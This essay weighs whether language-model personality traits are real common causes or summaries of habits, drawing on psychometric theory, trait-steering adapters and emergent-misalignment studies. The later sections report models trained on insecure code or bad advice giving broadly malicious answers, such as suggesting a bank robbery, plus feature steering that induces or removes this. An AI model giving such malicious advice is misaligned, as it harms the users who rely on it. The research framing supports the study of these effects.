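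In an earlier article, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), the same three psychologists explain why the attribute has to exist apart from the score. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model posits behind a set of observed scores. If John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, psychologists allow that Jane may still be more intelligent. The score can be wrong only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent, and that fact cannot just be who has the higher total, because then the total could never be wrong.

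They are much more cautious about what a latent variable does inside a person. Differences in intelligence may cause differences in scores between people, they argue, but it doesn't follow that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. When he completes the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he perceives the numbers, remembers how to add, tries out some rules and writes down 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps. They read "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" as a comparison between him and somebody else, rather than a claim about Einstein alone.

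A person's height can change along the same dimension on which people differ from each other. If platform shoes raise Einstein a few centimetres, he can reach the same shelves as a taller man. Nobody has shown this for most psychological traits. In one set of simulations, the number of latent variables differed from person to person, yet a model with only one or two fitted the population very well. So even if one dimension of agreeableness fits the scores of a hundred language models, there may be no single thing inside each language model that corresponds to it.

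The philosopher Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can only be a cause if it acts within the individual. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with making clear how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. The dispute is hard to settle by experiment on people, but an adapter with adjustable strength makes a roughly comparable experiment possible on networks, because it can vary the size of the difference between two of them.

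### One cause or a summary

Statistical models can connect a trait to its scores in two ways. In a *common-cause model*, the trait causes the scores. Dominance, for instance, causes people to say both that they would make good military leaders and that they like jobs with power over others. In a *composite model*, the trait is a summary of the scores. Socioeconomic status is a summary of this kind, combining income, education and neighbourhood. It goes up when a person gets a raise, but it doesn't cause the raise.

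Two small networks show how the distinction applies to training. Each has four outputs, which score apologizing, conceding a point, praising and cooperating. In the first network, a single hidden unit feeds all four outputs through weights of 3. In the second, each output has its own hidden unit, again with a weight of 3. Every hidden unit has an activation of 1, so every output is 3. Training on dialogues that display all four habits raises every activation to 2 and every output to 6.

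The two networks' scores now match each other both before and after training. But if we had trained only on apologies, the other three habits could also have risen in the first network, because they share a hidden unit with apologizing. They would not have risen if training had raised only the weight from that unit to the apology output. In the second network, they would have stayed at 3. When training on one habit also strengthens habits absent from the data, that is a sign of a common cause.

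A good statistical fit is a much weaker sign. Borsboom and colleagues mention a demonstration in which coin tosses, treated as test answers, fitted a standard latent variable model perfectly. They also point out that the correlations behind the Big Five would fit six distinct *types* of person equally well.

A composite can carry real information. Socioeconomic status can help to predict health, and an average of four habits can help a developer decide which model to release. But if agreeableness is a composite, "the model apologized because it is agreeable" explains nothing, since the apology is part of what "agreeable" summarizes. A realist about the trait therefore needs the habits it summarizes to have a common cause.

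### Traits with very many genes

Human height is a useful comparison because it depends on many genes, most of which have a tiny effect. Two people can be equally tall with different sets of variants. No single gene accounts for the variation in height the way the gene in Waters's fruit flies accounted for theirs, but nobody concludes from this that height is unreal.

The comparison with height helps a realist answer the objection that a weight difference is too spread out to have anything to do with a real trait. However, we are sure that height is real because we can measure it with a stick, without any theory of genes. Borsboom and colleagues make the more general point that height's definition doesn't depend on how people differ from each other. Agreeableness has no such measure, so the comparison removes one objection to its reality without giving a reason to believe in it.

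The comparison of weights to genes also fails in one respect. Genes help to build a body, but the length of the bones and other tissues realizes a person's height. A network's weights take part in producing each answer, so they are more like the bones, and the training data are more like the genes.

### Adapters as dials

*Persona Cartography* (2026) comes closest to the experiment with the platform shoes. The researchers trained ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to amplify and one to suppress each of the Big Five traits. They repeated much of the work on five Qwen and Gemma models, the largest of which had 32 billion weights.

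For each adapter, the researchers wrote a short description of a character who is high or low in one trait and doesn't vary on the other four. A teacher model wrote pairs of answers, one in character and one out of character, and the researchers trained the adapter to favour the in-character answer. They then trained it further on text in which the model reflected on itself and talked to itself. Finally, they scored the models with a multiple-choice questionnaire and a judge model calibrated against human-validated ratings.

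Each of the ten adapters shifted its target trait more than any other trait. Increasing an adapter's strength mostly moved the trait steadily in one direction, and multiplying the adapter by −1 reversed its effect. In one test, Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express frustration when a problem has no solution, did so more with the high-neuroticism adapter and less with the low-neuroticism one. Inverting the high-neuroticism adapter had much the same effect as using the low-neuroticism one.

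The adapters' effects also roughly added up. With a suppressor for conscientiousness and an amplifier for extraversion installed together, each trait ended up close to where its own adapter alone would have put it, though the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. Over 15-turn conversations, the adapter for low openness kept working, while an instruction to be less open gradually wore off.

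The researchers normally used adapters of rank 64, but the traits remained strong even at rank 1. We would expect this if a trait needs few dimensions. As in the small matrix above, a rank-1 difference still changes weights all over each matrix, but it moves each matrix's output along one line.

Turning up the dial would strengthen the habits just as smoothly if they had no common cause inside the network, so the smooth rise is not evidence for one. In the network with four separate hidden units, the weight difference has four parts, and doubling its strength doubles all four. The habits rise together because the engineer's dial, a common cause outside the network, scales all four parts at once.

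Other results suggest that the unity came partly from the training data. In weight space, the amplifier and the suppressor for a trait pointed in partly opposite directions, and along the main directions of variation they lay on opposite sides of the original model, like two ends of a single axis. Versions that didn't take both answers of each pair from the teacher did not produce this arrangement. The teacher was also given a description of the whole trait, so any habits it associated with agreeableness entered the data together.

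The adapters also leaked into other traits, which the researchers think may reflect the teacher's own associations. Human traits correlate too, so some leakage is no argument against realism. The control adapter is more troubling. The researchers trained it in the same way, but on a character that doesn't vary on any of the five traits. When a user wrongly told the model that it had made a mistake, the control adapter changed the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Someone who compared the agreeable model only with its base would have attributed the whole change to agreeableness.

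The researchers also tried the adapters on blends of the chat model and the raw pretrained model, made by averaging their weights. The adapters still worked on a blend only a quarter of the way from the raw model to the chat model. The results got worse closer to the raw model, but this may be because raw models are bad at filling in questionnaires. The traits therefore don't seem to need the complete chat model, though all the blends are closely related to it.

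A more distant base model, trained only on text from before 1930, was harder to work with. The researchers had to rewrite the descriptions and questions in the language of the time, and even then only some of the new adapters clearly worked.

### Variation within one model

The same researchers also looked for traits without deciding in advance what they were. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hold 2,500 conversations with simulated users, covering 25 user types and 100 scenarios. After each conversation, the model answered a questionnaire with 72 either-or items. Using factor analysis, a method for identifying a few latent variables behind many correlated answers, the researchers found four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution.

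These factors vary between conversations, so they are more like moods than traits, and a weight difference doesn't realize them. All 2,500 conversations used the same weights, so the difference between this model and any reference model was the same in each. Like the tension in the ten mousetraps, that difference can't explain why the model showed more initiative in one conversation than in another. The explanation has to lie in what varied, such as the user, the scenario, the random choice of tokens and the resulting activations.

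The weights may still explain why this model has these moods and not others, or what its average initiative is. The researchers trained two adapters, an amplifier and a suppressor, to shift initiative. The amplifier raised it, while the suppressor had a weaker and less specific effect, and both lowered epistemic caution. So a change in the weights can move a model along a dimension on which it already varies between conversations, though these adapters also had side effects.

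*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) instead studies variation between models. It analyses records of AI agents doing real tasks and finds six stable factors that depend on which model powers the agent. Two concern how the agent works (planful and deliberate) and four concern its language (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). Differences in weights could well explain these factors, although you can't subtract one model's weights from another's if their architectures differ.

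The two sets of factors share little beyond some words about style. They come from different models, tasks and measures, so we can't conclude much from the mismatch. If researchers found the same dimensions within one model and between many, initiative would be more like height. Until they do, the name of a factor found in one kind of data is a poor guide to what causes the scores in the other.

### A candidate for a common cause

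The best evidence for a common cause comes from *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, gave malicious answers to many kinds of questions after training on code with security holes. The training data didn't cover those questions, so the change had spread far beyond the habit of writing insecure code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields showed no such change.

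To find out what the misaligned models shared, the researchers compared activations before and after training. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that describes each activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Their dictionary had 2.1 million. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run the original and the retrained model on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and record how much each feature's average activity rises.
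2. Take the 1,000 features that rise the most and add each one's direction to the original model's activations.
3. Keep the ten that make the original model most misaligned without making it incoherent.

The most effective of the ten, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the retrained models less so. The subtraction is better evidence, because the researchers had selected the features for their effect when added. The change in this feature also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

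The repair generalized beyond its training data, as the damage had. Wang and colleagues briefly trained the insecure-code model on correct health advice. Its misaligned answers fell to 0.5 percent, although the new data contained no code. Yet it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model repaired with secure code. The broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code evidently don't depend on exactly the same things.

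The toxic persona feature accounts for much of the bad behaviour, but the same paper contains much of the evidence against a single common cause. There are nine other features, many of them connected with sarcasm, and they have different effects. The toxic persona feature leads to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, which a satire feature can produce. Models trained on different data also had different profiles of bad behaviour, none of which matched the profile of any one feature. When only 5 percent of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active but the misalignment score was still 0, so some extra activity is not enough to produce the behaviour.

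*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refines the comparison to cancel out features that shift only because of the subject matter. It ranks the features separately for each field and prioritizes those that appear in several rankings. This is a sensible way to look for a shared cause, but the overlap among the chosen features is partly a result of how they were selected, so it isn't independent evidence that such a cause exists.

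Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Since the words were identical, the activation differences reflect who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf summarized these differences with four directions in each of four fields. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets would score about 0.0008.

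Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the untrained model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. But when Nadaf removed the directions from the weight updates, the model became as misaligned as it did without any removal. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the disposition either. After the most precise edit, about 97 percent of the activation pattern formed again in the directions the edit had cleared.

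If this holds up, many different weight changes can make the model enter the same state by producing the same narrow set of activation patterns, and any particular weight difference is just one of them. That would support the view that the trait is real, but it would weaken the case for identifying the trait with the weight difference.

However, this evidence comes from one researcher and one model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. A model that hasn't learned that behaviour can't generalize from it, so the drop to zero doesn't show that the directions specifically cause the generalization. Another result avoids this problem. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields caused more broad misalignment than one would expect from merging four separate weight changes, even after allowing for the greater variety,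 whereas the effects of separate habits should simply have added up.

### Realists and sceptics

A realist can argue from these experiments that misalignment behaves like one thing. Training a model to be misaligned in one field also makes it misaligned in others, and repairing it in one field helps repair it in others. The same few directions become active in models trained on quite different data, and pushing against them reduces the misalignment. This argument doesn't depend on how many weights the training changed.

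The sceptic's best reply is that the network has only a collection of habits, and the people who wrote the trait's description united them into a trait. Researchers decide which answers count as misaligned, average them into one score and then search millions of features for those that move the average, so it isn't surprising that they find some. With the Big Five, the teacher put the associated habits into the data together, and a model that had learned them separately would score just as high.

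For misalignment, the realist has the stronger argument, because the advice about cars contained nothing about bank robbery. But the ten features and the varying profiles suggest that "misaligned" covers a few related causes rather than one. *Persona Cartography* doesn't settle the question for the Big Five, because its adapters learned each trait all at once.

Researchers could narrow this down by training one adapter only on apologizing, another only on conceding points, and so on, each with its own control adapter and with data that a person had checked for the other habits. A realist should expect the untrained habits to rise well above the controls, and to rise together whichever habit the adapter had learned. A realist should also expect to find a feature that mediates this effect. Suppressing that feature while the model answers should lower all the habits at once, and the habits should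 be largely uncorrelated among answers in which the feature is equally active.

The sceptic should expect the habits to change separately. Or they might change together in a pattern that depends on the teacher, so that apologies increase with praise after training on one teacher's data and with caution after training on another's. Results could also differ between traits. Malice might have a common cause while agreeableness has none, and a personality profile of a language model would then list real dispositions alongside mere averages.
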